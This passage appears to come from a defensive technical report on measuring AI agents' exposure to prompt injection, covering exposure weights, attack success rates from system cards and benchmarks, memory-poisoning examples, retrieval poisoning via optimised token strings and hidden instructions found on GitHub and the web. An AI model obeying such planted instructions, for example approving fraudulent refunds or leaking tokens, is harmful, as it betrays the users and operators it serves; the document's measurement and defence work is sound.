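Benchmarks also miss some entry points. Of the 25 benchmark papers in the same survey, 14 test tool replies and 9 test user queries, but only one tests persistent memory and none test messages between agents. A company that used these counts as weights would give messages between agents a weight of zero, even if its agents exchanged them constantly.

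The counts also depend on how each reviewer defines the layers. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2025), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, reviewed 85 papers and placed 66% in a perception layer and only 4.7% in an action layer, which covers tool misuse, code injection and escapes from restricted environments. Of the 144 assignments Chu made from 116 papers, 27 (about 19%) were to the tool execution layer. Much of the difference probably comes from indirect prompt injection, which Chu classifies under tools and Hossain and colleagues classify under perception. Hossain and colleagues call the action layer's small share misaligned with real-world risk. They may be right, but a count of papers does not measure attacks or losses, so it cannot establish this.

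Chu makes a similar argument about slow attacks on the three highest layers (coordination, ecosystem and governance), which received only 9 of the 144 assignments. Chu coded the papers alone and put ambiguous ones in the lower layer and the faster class, which moves papers out of this group. But the share stayed below 9% in Chu's own robustness analysis, so the shortage of research is probably real. Chu also claims that these attacks are the most severe, but the counts do not measure severity.

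### One mailbox or ten folders

The published lists differ in length partly because no property of a system determines how finely to divide it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun divide the same attack surface into seven headings in their text, eight rows in a table and ten numbered surfaces in a diagram. A metric that counted each item as 1 would score the system at 7, 8 or 10, depending on which list it used.

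The shop's mail connector shows how much the total depends on how finely the analyst divides the entry points. With the damage potential-effort ratios used earlier, the mailbox scores 5/1 = 5 and the policy store 5/3, or about 1.67, for a total of about 6.67. If the analyst lists the mailbox's ten folders separately, each with a ratio of 5, mail contributes 50 and the total rises to about 51.67, even though the assistant reads the same emails. If the analyst instead lists the mailbox once and the 30 pages of the refund policy separately, the policy contributes 50 and mail only 5, which makes the staff-only documents look ten times as exposed as a mailbox that anyone can write to.

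Measured flows avoid this problem. Suppose that the 40 hostile emails a month all arrive in two of the ten folders. The orders folder receives 30, of which 1% produce an undeserved refund, and the returns folder receives 10, of which 5% do. At 150 dollars per refund, the ten folders contribute

30 × 0.01 × 150 + 10 × 0.05 × 150 + 8 × 0 = 45 + 75 + 0 = 120 dollars per month.

The mailbox as a single entry point gives the same answer:

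40 × 0.02 × 150 = 120 dollars per month.

The answers agree because splitting an entry point also splits its flow. If part j of an entry point receives wⱼ hostile items and each succeeds with probability pⱼ, the whole has

w = Σⱼ wⱼ and p = Σⱼ wⱼpⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ

so the product w × p equals Σⱼ wⱼpⱼ for any division, and with the same severity s for every part, so do the losses.

This equality can fail if the analyst counts a message more than once because the mail program shows it in several folders, or doesn't weight the average probability for the whole mailbox by flow. The weighted average here is 2%. The plain average of 1% and 5% is 3%, which would put the loss at 180 dollars.

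The analyst still has to decide how finely to divide the entry points. A sensible rule is to split one wherever the writers, the time of reading or the available tools differ, since those differences can change the exposure, the probability or the harm. Splitting further lets the shop compare defences for individual folders, but each new row needs its own tests to estimate p. If no one has measured the flows, as with a system that is not yet in use, the analyst has to use fixed weights. The metric then depends on the division, so comparisons between versions are meaningful only if the analyst keeps the division the same.

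### Attacks that wait in memory

Many attacks take effect as soon as the model reads them, but some take effect later. Chu illustrates the delay with a hypothetical help-desk agent. A customer attaches a PDF receipt to a routine complaint. Tiny print in the PDF tells the agent to remember to approve a certain user's refund requests above 500 dollars without checking them. The agent saves this in its summary and answers the complaint normally. Six weeks later, it retrieves the summary while handling another request and approves a fraudulent refund of 2,000 dollars. Neither session's log contains evidence of the whole attack, because the first shows an ordinary complaint and the second shows an ordinary refund.

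This attack passes through two entries in the inventory, the incoming message and the memory store, and a careless analyst will count it twice. In the earlier example, the shop's assistant read 40 hostile emails a month, which led to 0.8 refunds, and 5 planted notes, which led to 0.5. The total was 1.3 refunds, or 195 dollars. Suppose all the planted notes came from those emails, and a thorough tester followed each email for several months and recorded every refund it eventually caused. The success rate for email would then be 1.3/40, or 3.25%, and the email row alone would come to 195 dollars. Adding 75 dollars for the notes would raise the total to 270, although the attackers obtained only 195.

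To prevent this, the analyst should count each harmful action under the entry point that brought the attacker's text into the session where the action happened. A refund issued while the assistant is handling the hostile email counts under email, while one issued weeks later, after the assistant has loaded a planted note, counts under notes. Counting both kinds of refund under email and dropping the row for notes would give the same total but would not show how much the shop could save by protecting the assistant's memory.

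The inventory should still record that the notes come from email. If the shop closes the mailbox, it eventually saves the full 195 dollars a month, not just 120, because attackers can no longer plant new notes by email. The full saving is not immediate because notes already in the store remain dangerous until someone deletes them. A measurement in the first month of a new system will probably be too low, because attackers have had little time to fill its memory.

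*A Survey on Agentic Security* makes a similar separation when it classifies papers, with one column for where an attack enters and another for where the agent's behaviour first goes wrong. A poisoned memory that enters through a user's query and takes effect at retrieval therefore counts as one attack. Test data for such attacks are scarce. *VeriGrey* (2026), a method for testing agents, covers only attacks within a single session, and a benchmark that clears the context between tasks cannot detect memory poisoning.

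Some slow harms do not fit into the sum. Chu describes agents whose behaviour drifts as biased information accumulates in their memory, with no single planted item causing the change. An exposure weight that counts hostile items does not measure this drift, so the analyst should report it separately.

### Signs that something is missing

An inventory drawn from design documents will miss text that no one thought of as input. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) describes four security advisories about such text. OpenClaw put details of Slack channels at the start of the system prompt, copied headers from error logs into the context, displayed the names of linked resources as the agent's memory, and included folder names from file paths. Its developers had treated all four as information and had not considered that someone could write a channel or folder name that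 looked like an instruction. An analyst would have found each of these strings in logs of the full context if they had traced names and labels as carefully as messages.

Tools that appear while the agent is working are another warning sign. *MemLineage* assumes a fixed set of tools, which makes an inventory easy to complete, but many agents can acquire more. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026) demonstrates an attack on Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, through skills, which are packages of instructions that extend what an agent can do. When the agent reads any file in a folder supplied by the attacker, the software also loads the skills stored there. If the agent then uses the malicious skill, a command runs on the user's computer. A list of tools made when the agent started would not include that skill.

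In the formula, loading the skill belongs to exposure because it is certain once the agent reads a file in the folder, while using the skill belongs to the exploitation probability because it depends on the model's decision. An analyst who attributed the whole chain to the model's susceptibility would overlook the easiest remedy, which is to stop the software from loading skills from untrusted folders.

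Two checks can find such gaps. The analyst can compare the inventory with the tools that appear in a week of logs, and investigate any tool the inventory lacks. The analyst can also put a unique, harmless phrase in each outside source, such as an email, a calendar invitation or a file name, and search the logged contexts for it. If a phrase turns up in a context that, according to the inventory, its source cannot reach, the inventory is missing a path. Both checks cover only what happened during the test, so they may miss a rarely used feature.

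The analyst could start from a more complete list if vendors disclosed more. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* reports that vendors often do not say which sources their software loads or when, and proposes that they publish a context manifest listing each source, its role and scope, and the rules for loading it. Chu proposes a broader agent bill of materials, which also covers model weights, training history, prompts and connected tool servers, and has released a format and a program to check it. Either document would describe the product as the vendor ships it. A customer who later connects a new tool server or opens an unfamiliar folder can add entry points the vendor never listed, so the operator has to repeat the log checks after such changes.

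## Setting exposure weights

Each row of the inventory needs an exposure weight before it can be included in the sum. The weight depends on who can write to the entry point, how often attackers do so, and how often the model reads what they wrote. If an analyst can estimate all of these, the weight is the expected number of hostile items the model reads in a stated period. A weight of 0.1 a month means the model reads one hostile item every ten months on average.

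### Counting reads

A read is one item entering the context during one task. An email that stays in the context for ten model calls counts once if testers measured the exploitation probability over the whole task. If they measured it per call, the weight must also include the number of calls.

The exposure weight includes only hostile inputs that get past any filter. If 100 hostile emails a month reach the shop and a filter quarantines 60, the weight is 40. Microsoft's customer notice *MC1422060* (2026) announces a filter that quarantines emails when it detects prompt injection with high confidence. Tests of the model often start after the filtering stage. The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026) describes an attack that uses a single email to plant a false note in an agent's memory. The researchers began each test with the email already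 in the inbox, so an analyst who uses their success rates has to account for filtering in the exposure weight.

The number of reads per item varies widely. An assistant usually reads an email once, but it reads a stored document every time a search returns it. MemGhost targets the core memory files that an agent loads in every session, so an agent that starts 60 sessions a month reads a planted note 60 times in that month.

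### One document against twenty emails

Suppose a company's assistant answers 5,000 questions a month from a document collection to which only the company's 50 suppliers can add. It also reads a public mailbox that receives twenty hostile emails a month, each of which it reads once. An attacker plants a document that the search returns for 2% of questions. The monthly reads are then

document: 5,000 × 0.02 = 100

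emails: 20 × 1 = 20.

Far fewer people can write to the collection, yet the model reads hostile text from it five times as often.

This comparison assumes an attacker has already planted the document. Anyone can send a hostile email, but planting the document requires a dishonest supplier or a stolen account. If each supplier has a 0.2% chance per month of letting an attacker in, the chance that at least one of the 50 does so is about 10%, and the expected number of reads falls to 0.1 × 100 = 10, half the figure for the mailbox. The two figures would be equal if the chance of at least one supplier letting an attacker in were 20%.

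A planted document also stays until someone removes it. If attackers plant 0.1 documents a month and each stays for six months, the collection holds 0.6 hostile documents on average, and the weight is

0.1 documents per month × 6 months × 5,000 queries per month × 0.02 = 60 reads per month.

The collection is again the more exposed of the two. The average combines long stretches with no hostile reads and others with 100 a month, and this variation matters if the harm can happen only once.

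Injected instructions can stay on a web page for a long time. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) looked for archived copies of pages that contained injected instructions in October 2025. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection at that time. A snapshot is more likely to include long-lived injections, so this figure probably overstates how long a typical one lasts.

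### How often a search returns planted text

The 2% in the example is hard to estimate because it depends on how well the attacker writes for the search software. Chang, Bao and colleagues tested this in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026), using 11 public collections of between 26,000 and 8.8 million documents. For each of 100 queries per collection, they planted one hostile document and checked whether it appeared among the top five results. Documents containing only the malicious instructions never appeared in the top five.

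Chang and colleagues then put a short string of tokens in front of the instructions. An attacker with access to the service that converts text into numbers for the search can measure how close a document is to a query. Their program generates 5,000 random strings, scores each by how close it brings the document to the chosen query, and keeps the best fifth. It then makes the tokens that are common in those strings more likely in the next round, for 30 rounds.

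Strings of five to ten tokens put the hostile document in the top five for nearly every query on seven of the collections. On two harder collections, strings of about 15 tokens typically did so for more than 80% of queries. Finding a string cost as little as $0.21 per query. An older method, copying the query into the document, worked for only about 20% of queries on one of the harder collections.

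The size of the collection made no visible difference, but attacks failed more often when many clean documents closely matched the query. A company therefore gains little protection from a large collection, and more from good documents on the questions people ask. The attacker also needs a fair idea of which conversion model the system uses. Strings tuned on a small Qwen model worked for only 10% of queries on OpenAI's model, although strings tuned on OpenAI's model worked for an average of 74% of queries across the models tested.

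These rates apply to each targeted query, not to all queries. Suppose an attacker tunes a document for a question that staff ask ten times a month, and the search returns it 95% of the time. The document then reaches the model 9.5 times a month on average. Applying the 95% to all 5,000 queries that month would give 4,750, which is 500 times too high. Even 9.5 may be too high, because Chang and colleagues tested the exact queries they had tuned for, and staff will phrase the question in different ways.

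Exposure also depends on the system's settings. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a contest in which attackers sent emails to a simulated assistant, set its difficulty levels partly by varying how many emails the search returned, how it ranked them and how many the mailbox held. The operator of a real system can measure the effect of such settings by putting the marker phrases used to check the inventory into test documents and counting how often they turn up. Some of the documents should be tuned to common questions, or the test will reproduce only Chang and colleagues' result for untuned text.

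### Why the Retrieval Risk Score can miss a hostile document

Dehghantanha proposes a measure for the set of documents that a single query returns. In the Retrieval Risk Score, each document dᵢ has a risk r(dᵢ), based on signs such as an untrusted source or wording that gives orders. It also has a reliance weight αᵢ, such as its share of the model's attention or of the citations in the answer. The reliance weights add up to 1, so the score is a weighted average:

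RRS = Σᵢ αᵢ × r(dᵢ)

When the score is high, the software can require human approval or restrict the agent's tools.

Suppose a search returns one hostile document with a risk of 0.9 and four clean ones with a risk of 0.05 each, and the model relies on all five equally. The score is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22. If the search returns 19 clean documents with the hostile one, the score drops to 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.09. Software that restricts tools when the score exceeds 0.2 would do so only in the first case, although the model reads the same hostile document in both.

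The reliance weights can make this worse. A model can follow a planted instruction to send out a file without citing it in the answer, so the hostile document's share of the citations may be zero. Citation shares are also available only after the model has answered, which may be too late to stop the file from being sent. Checking the highest single risk, which is 0.9 in both cases, avoids these problems. For the exposure weight, the hostile document counts as one read no matter how many clean documents come with it.

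### How common hostile text is

In four places where researchers have counted planted instructions, the rates differ by a factor of more than 10,000.

| Where | What the researchers counted | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub issues, pull requests and comments | Hidden attacks on other people's agents | 0.3 items |
| GitHub README files | Hidden attacks on other people's agents | 2 files |
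| Web pages | Injected instructions of any kind | 8 pages |
| CVs | Injected instructions of any kind | About 10,000 CVs |

The GitHub figures come from *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026), which also cites the figure for CVs from a study of résumé screening. Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub does not display but an agent still receives, and found 43 attacks. One was in an ordinary-looking bug report for Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent. The report contained hidden instructions for the project's own issue-handling agent to copy an access token somewhere it could leak.

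The rate of attacks per item was higher in READMEs than in issues, although access alone suggests that issues are more dangerous. Anyone with a GitHub account can write an issue, but only a project's maintainers can write its README. The README rate rests on four attacks with only two distinct texts, so it does not establish that READMEs are worse. Attacks in issues target the project's own agents, while attacks in READMEs target visitors' agents, so a maintainer and a visitor should weight the two sources differently.

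The web figure is from Khodayari and colleagues, who found injected instructions on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages in a public web archive. Nakibly and Babo give 13 per million for the same study, but they count instructions instead of pages and include some that Khodayari's team found through targeted searches elsewhere.

An agent that read 50,000 pages a month, drawn evenly from the archive, would come across about 0.4 pages with injected instructions, while a recruiter's assistant that read 300 CVs a month would come across about three such CVs. Job candidates have an obvious motive to plant instructions, and the assistant reads every CV it receives.

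Before using one of these rates, the analyst has to check that it counts text that could cause the harmful action in question. Khodayari and colleagues found 15,387 injected instructions, many meant to disrupt data collection or protect content, and only 13 meant to extract data. Nakibly and Babo found 2,281 hidden texts addressed to AI systems in issues, pull requests and comments, but two thirds were projects' messages to their own agents. Counting all 2,281 as attacks would overstate the attack rate about fiftyfold.

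An average rate can also be far too low for a prominent target. The Gemini CLI project received four of the 43 attacks between March and August 2026, while its GitHub issue and pull request numbers rose by about 7,300. At the average rate, that many items would contain about 0.002 attacks. Choosing a heavily attacked project exaggerates the contrast, but 19 of the 43 attacks were on repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. On the web, however, Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates on the 10,000 most popular sites, so an agent that mostly reads well-known sites should have a lower weight.

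All these rates are probably too low, because the searches missed some attacks. Khodayari and colleagues looked for known phrases, and Nakibly and Babo looked only for hidden text. The rates also change over time. Google scanned several versions of the same web archive and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, though it did not publish the underlying rate. The archive leaves out most social media.

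### Estimating a rate for mail

Reports on email describe attacks but not how common they are. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* describes a campaign, analysed by the security company Barracuda, in which emails carried a conventional lure for the recipient and hidden instructions for the recipient's AI assistant. Barracuda did not say how widespread these emails were. In IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks*, a threat detection engineer at Sublime Security reports "a few dozen" unique cases of hidden text in one week, but the article does not give the number of emails the company checked. Those emails were meant to get past AI spam filters, not to hijack assistants.

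Automatic detectors do not fill the gap. Microsoft (2026) searched email for a range of invisible characters that attackers can use to hide instructions, and mainly found finance-themed phishing that used the same characters to evade filters. On GitHub, an AI classifier labelled 1,019 texts as attacks, but Nakibly and Babo confirmed only 32 when they reviewed them by hand.

An operator can estimate how often its mail contains injections by checking a random sample by hand. If a reviewer finds none in 3,000 emails, the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, since the upper 95% confidence limit when none are found is about 3 divided by the sample size. For a mailbox that receives 10,000 emails a month, that still allows up to ten hostile emails a month, so finding none in the sample does not justify a weight of zero.

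### Access ranks

A system that is not yet in use has no mail to sample or searches to log. The simplest substitute is to rank entry points by the access an attacker needs. For example, level 1 entry points could be those writable by anyone, level 2 by anyone who registers, level 3 by customers or suppliers, level 4 by staff and level 5 by administrators. Dehghantanha's list of preconditions helps with less obvious cases. Poisoning a search index requires the ability to change the collection, while attacking through messages between agents requires an open channel or weak authentication.

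As with the shop's notes, the rank must reflect who wrote the text, not where it is stored. Microsoft describes several ways outsiders can write to an assistant's memory, including links that open the assistant with a prefilled prompt.

Ranks reflect who can write to an entry point, but not how often attackers write to it or how often the model reads what they wrote. Dividing 1 by the rank gives a number that fits the formula, but the distance between levels is still arbitrary, which is the problem that reversed the order of the two file servers. In the company example, the mailbox gets a weight of 1 and the supplier collection gets 1/3, whether staff ask five questions a month or 5,000.

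### The CVSS exploitability fields

CVSS, the scoring system for individual software flaws, is a more detailed substitute. Version 3.1 uses four fields, each with a fixed set of possible values, to describe how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw.

| Field | What it records | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | How remote the attacker can be | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
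| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | The access an attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction (UI) | Whether another person must take part | None 0.85, required 0.62 |

The values for low and high privileges rise to 0.68 and 0.5 if the flaw lets an attacker harm components beyond the vulnerable one. The exploitability score is a product:

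exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The fields suit an attacker who acts on the vulnerable program directly, not one who plants text for it to fetch. Emails, web pages and shared documents can all come from anywhere on the internet, so their attack vector is usually "network", which does little to distinguish one entry point from another.

The complexity field reflects that a planted document has to appear in the search results. But it has only two values, so it cannot distinguish a document returned for 2% of queries from one returned for 90%. The privileges field works like an access rank, and assigning it also requires tracing the text back to its writer.

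User interaction is the hardest field to apply. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, notes that an attack may succeed without any input from the user. An attack on an assistant that automatically reads new mail clearly needs no interaction. But if an employee asks an ordinary question and the search returns a planted document, the employee has taken part without doing anything unusual. CVSS version 4.0 separates this passive interaction from active interaction, such as following a link or accepting a warning. Neither version records how often the interaction happens.

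In the company example, the mailbox has the easiest value in every field and scores 3.9. The collection also has low complexity, but an attacker needs a supplier's account and an employee has to ask a question, so it scores 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.62, or about 2.1. Ranking the two by expected reads can put either one first.

| Measure | Mailbox | Supplier collection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 divided by access rank | 1 | 0.33 |
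| CVSS 3.1 exploitability | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Reads a month, document present 10% of the time | 20 | 10 |
| Reads a month, document present 60% of the time | 20 | 60 |

A full CVSS score also includes the impact of a flaw, but not how often attackers try to exploit it. Hive Security gives a score of 9.3 out of 10 for EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that could leak company data without any action by the user. That score is the same whether a company receives a thousand emails that exploit the flaw or none.

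An analyst who uses the exploitability score as the exposure weight also risks counting one obstacle twice. Attack complexity can include conditions that affect whether an attack works after the model has read the text, and the exploitation probability already covers those. The analyst should therefore judge complexity only by what happens before the model reads the text, such as whether the text gets through the mail filter or into the search results.

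## Estimating the probability that an attack succeeds

A hostile item in the context does no harm unless the model acts on it. The exploitation probability, p, is the chance that it does. No one can calculate p from a model's design, so testers attack the system many times and measure the attack success rate, which is the fraction of attacks that succeed. This rate is a good estimate of p only if the test attacks resemble the ones the system will face.

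### Running a test

Testers could build a copy of the shop's assistant with its own mailbox and a dummy payment service. They would put a hostile email in the mailbox, ask the assistant to answer the day's mail, and check whether the dummy service received a refund order. Then they would reset the mailbox and the notes and try the next email. If 6 of 300 emails produce a refund order, the attack success rate is 2%.

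Dehghantanha proposes a version of this measure, the Unsafe Action Rate (UAR):

UAR = scenarios in which the agent violates policy / all scenarios tested

The scenarios used to calculate the UAR can include ordinary tasks as well as attacks. If the agent violates policy in 10 of 100 attacks and in none of 100 ordinary tasks, its UAR is 5% but the attack success rate is 10%. The UAR also counts every kind of violation equally, so looking up the wrong customer's order counts as much as paying an undeserved refund. To estimate p, the analyst should include only attacks and count only the harmful action in question. Dehghantanha allows for narrower versions of the UAR, such as a rate for data leaks alone.

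Dehghantanha also defines a Policy Adherence Rate, the share of the agent's actions that comply with policy. This rate can hide failures in long tasks. If an agent takes 20 actions per task and one of them is an undeserved refund, its adherence rate is 95% and its UAR is 100%.

Testers also need a reliable way to tell whether an attack succeeded. In *Risky-Bench*, a language model judged each run and two people checked every verdict, correcting fewer than 5%. A second model disagreed with the first in 3.4% of cases. Errors of this size matter little when the success rate is 40%, but they can badly distort a low rate. If a judge wrongly marks 3% of failed attacks as successes, a true rate of 0.5% will look like about 3.5%. When successes are rare, testers should use a direct check, such as the dummy service's record of refunds.

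The count should include only attacks that the model read. The exposure weight already covers whether an item reaches the context, so counting planted pages that the model never opened would account for exposure twice. In an older browser test, Anthropic calculated the rate as a percentage of the attacks each model encountered.

### Conditions that change the rate

AI developers publish attack success rates in system cards, which are reports on a model's capabilities and safety tests. Two of the most detailed recent ones are Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Both include results from the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which the security company Gray Swan built with AI developers and the British and American government institutes for AI security and standards. The benchmark grew out of a public competition in which people tried to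 hijack AI agents (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). For the benchmark, participants attacked models in 28 new scenarios, and the organisers kept attacks that worked on several models.

The table shows how much the rate depends on the test conditions. The row on tools comes from VentureBeat's report on an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. The last row compares the two system cards, and the other rows come from Anthropic's card.

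| Condition | Comparison | Attack success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, coding | 7.03% and 0.56% |
| Extended thinking | Claude Opus 4.8 without and with it, coding | 17.44% and 7.03% |
| Extended thinking | Claude Opus 4.8 without and with it, browsing | 17.8% and 31.5% |
| Tools | Claude Opus 4.6, coding and graphical interface | 0% and 17.8% |
| Defences | Claude Opus 4.8, browsing, without and with "auto mode" | 31.5% and 0.08% |
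| Attempts allowed | GPT-5.6 Sol, 1 and 15 attempts | 3.1% and 20.0% |
| Set of attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol, 15 attempts, from sets of 1,130 and 1,810 attacks | 20.0% and 27.0% |

Extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it acts, made Opus 4.8 harder to hijack when coding but easier to hijack when browsing. An operator therefore can't assume that a setting which helps at one entry point will help at another.

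"With safeguards" is too vague a description of the defences. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's May 2026 card gave an attack success rate in the browser of 0.5% for Opus 4.8 with safeguards and thinking. The Opus 5 card gives 0.08% for Opus 4.8 with auto mode, which combines detectors that inspect incoming text with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. In Anthropic's tests of the later Claude Fable 5.1, a classifier could pass requests to Opus 4.8, as happens in Anthropic's products. The results describe the two models and the classifier together, so they may not apply to a customer whose software isn't set up this way.

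The estimate also depends on what counts as success. OpenAI placed agents in a simulated setting where they could find a message board with improper instructions, such as to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Either figure could be reported as the share of agents "compromised", but the higher one includes runs in which the agent did not follow the instructions.

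An attack success rate is usable only if it is reported with the model version and settings, the tools, the defences, the attacker's knowledge, the number of attempts and the definition of success. Dehghantanha also recommends that testers record the random seeds and the exact versions of prompts and policies, so that others can repeat the test.

### Published rates by entry point

*Risky-Bench* offers the most direct comparison between entry points because it attacks the same agents through five of them. The agents carry out tasks in food delivery, in-store services and travel booking, with 50 tasks for each entry point in each field. The overall attack success rate ranges from 25% to 60% across seven models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

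In food delivery, attacks in the user's request succeeded 20.3% of the time on average, and attacks in the environment, such as in product descriptions, succeeded 11.1% of the time. Adding the relevant safety rules to the system prompt reduced these rates to 4.6% and 4.4%. The rules helped much less against forged tool replies and altered system prompts, which still succeeded 45.3% and 43.4% of the time. Planted memories of earlier unsafe actions succeeded more than half the time against every model except Claude Haiku 4.5.

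These differences partly reflect how much access the attacker has. Someone who writes a product description controls one field among many, while the attacker in the tool tests can forge a reply that looks like a command from the system. In the shop's payment tool, a customer controls only the reference line, so the rate for product descriptions is a closer match and an analyst should not apply the 45.3%.

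The samples are also too small to rank models at a single entry point. Environmental attacks succeeded in 8 of 50 in-store tasks (16%) against Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 7 of 50 (14%) against Gemini 3 Flash. The 95% confidence interval for the 16% rate is about 8% to 29%.

Larger and newer models do much better in their developers' tests. The next table gives Anthropic's results for four Claude models with extended thinking and without additional safeguards. The IPI column shows the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. The other columns show the share of individual attempts that succeeded.

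| Model | IPI benchmark, 15 attempts | Coding | Graphical interface | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |

The coding and graphical tests used Shade, an automated attack tool from Gray Swan, with 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 graphical ones. The browser tests used attacks by professional testers, with ten attempts in each of 129 environments. Anthropic chose these environments so that the attack always reached the model.

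On the IPI benchmark, Anthropic reports an attack success rate within 15 attempts of 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, the most robust model from another company, and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards. It warns that its result for Gemini 3.1 Pro is not comparable, because participants targeted that model, among others, when they developed the attacks.

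OpenAI reports an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts for GPT-6 Astra with safeguards. This is about four times the rate for Opus 5, but the two rates are not directly comparable because OpenAI used the larger set of attacks, on which GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was also higher.

In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra resisted 99.99% of direct injection attacks and 99.79% of indirect ones, so indirect attacks succeeded about 20 times as often, though both success rates are very low. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the same pattern for the previous generation. In *Risky-Bench*, by contrast, attacks succeeded more often through the user's request than through the environment, probably because the two tests define a direct attack differently. OpenAI's attackers try to override the developer's instructions, while those in *Risky-Bench*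 disguise a harmful request as an ordinary preference, such as paying from someone else's account.

In the message board test, which covers messages between agents, the attack success rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for Astra. OpenAI repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52% probably overstates how often Sol would obey a typical message from another agent.

### Repeated attempts

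An attacker whose email fails can send another. If each attempt on a target succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If every target had a 10% success rate per attempt, ten attempts on each would succeed at least once against about 65% of targets. Suppose instead that half the targets had a 20% rate and the other half could not be hijacked. The average rate would still be 10%, but ten attempts would succeed at least once against only 0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or about 45% of targets. Ten attempts produce an average of one success per target in both cases, but in the mixed group those successes are concentrated on fewer targets.

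If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success for a given average success rate is highest when all targets have the same rate. Using the average rate in the formula therefore tends to overstate that chance, and published results show by how much. The figures for the older Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the rest come from Anthropic's card for Opus 5.

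| Test | Rate per attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, IPI benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 13 of 40 scenarios (33%) |
| Claude Opus 5, graphical interface | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 1 of 14 scenarios (7%) |

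In the last row, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all of them in one of the 14 scenarios. The success rate was about 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the others, so the average of 0.54% does not describe any of them well. A company that runs one assistant is comparable to a single scenario. A published average may therefore be far too high or far too low for it, and the company can find out which only by testing its own system.

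The harm determines whether the analyst needs the average or the chance of at least one success. The average is enough for undeserved refunds, because the shop pays for every one. For the theft of the customer database, the analyst needs the chance that at least one of the 40 emails succeeds, which is about 55% at a success rate of 2%.

Some success rates don't measure the effect of repeated attempts. *Risky-Bench* ran its agents at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model choose the most likely next token and so removes most randomness. Its rates are the share of tasks in which an attack worked. An attack that failed once would probably fail again if the attacker repeated it word for word.

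Repeated attempts also give the defender more chances to notice the attack. Suppose each hostile email succeeds 2% of the time, and the shop spots one in ten of the failures and permanently blocks the sender. Each email then has a 9.8% chance of getting the attacker blocked. An attacker who keeps trying until an email succeeds or the shop blocks them has a 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.098), or about 17%, chance of success. Without blocking, the attacker would eventually succeed. The protection is weaker if the attacker can open a new account.

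### Fixed and adaptive attackers

A fixed test uses the same list of attacks on every model. This makes it easy to repeat the test and compare models, but the test becomes less useful as developers train their models to resist such attacks. Anthropic has stopped reporting an earlier Gray Swan benchmark because Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. OpenAI has dropped two of its own prompt injection tests for the same reason.

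An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to what the model does. Anthropic warns that fixed tests can give a false sense of security, because a model may resist known attacks but remain vulnerable to new ones. In its results for Opus 4.8, a single attempt from the fixed IPI set succeeded 0.5% of the time, compared with 7.03% for the adaptive attacker in coding (14 times as high) and 31.5% for the professional testers' attacks in the browser (63 times as high). For Opus 5, the fixed rate was 0.2%, and the other two were about 3 and 19 times as high. The scenarios also differed, so adaptation accounts for only part of these gaps, and its share can't be determined from these figures.

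The choice of test can change which model looks safer. On the fixed IPI set, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.6% of the time against Mythos 5 and 5.9% of the time against Sonnet 5. In the browser test, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded about 32 times as often as attacks on Sonnet 5. A company choosing a model for a browser agent from the IPI scores alone would have picked the one more vulnerable to browser attacks.

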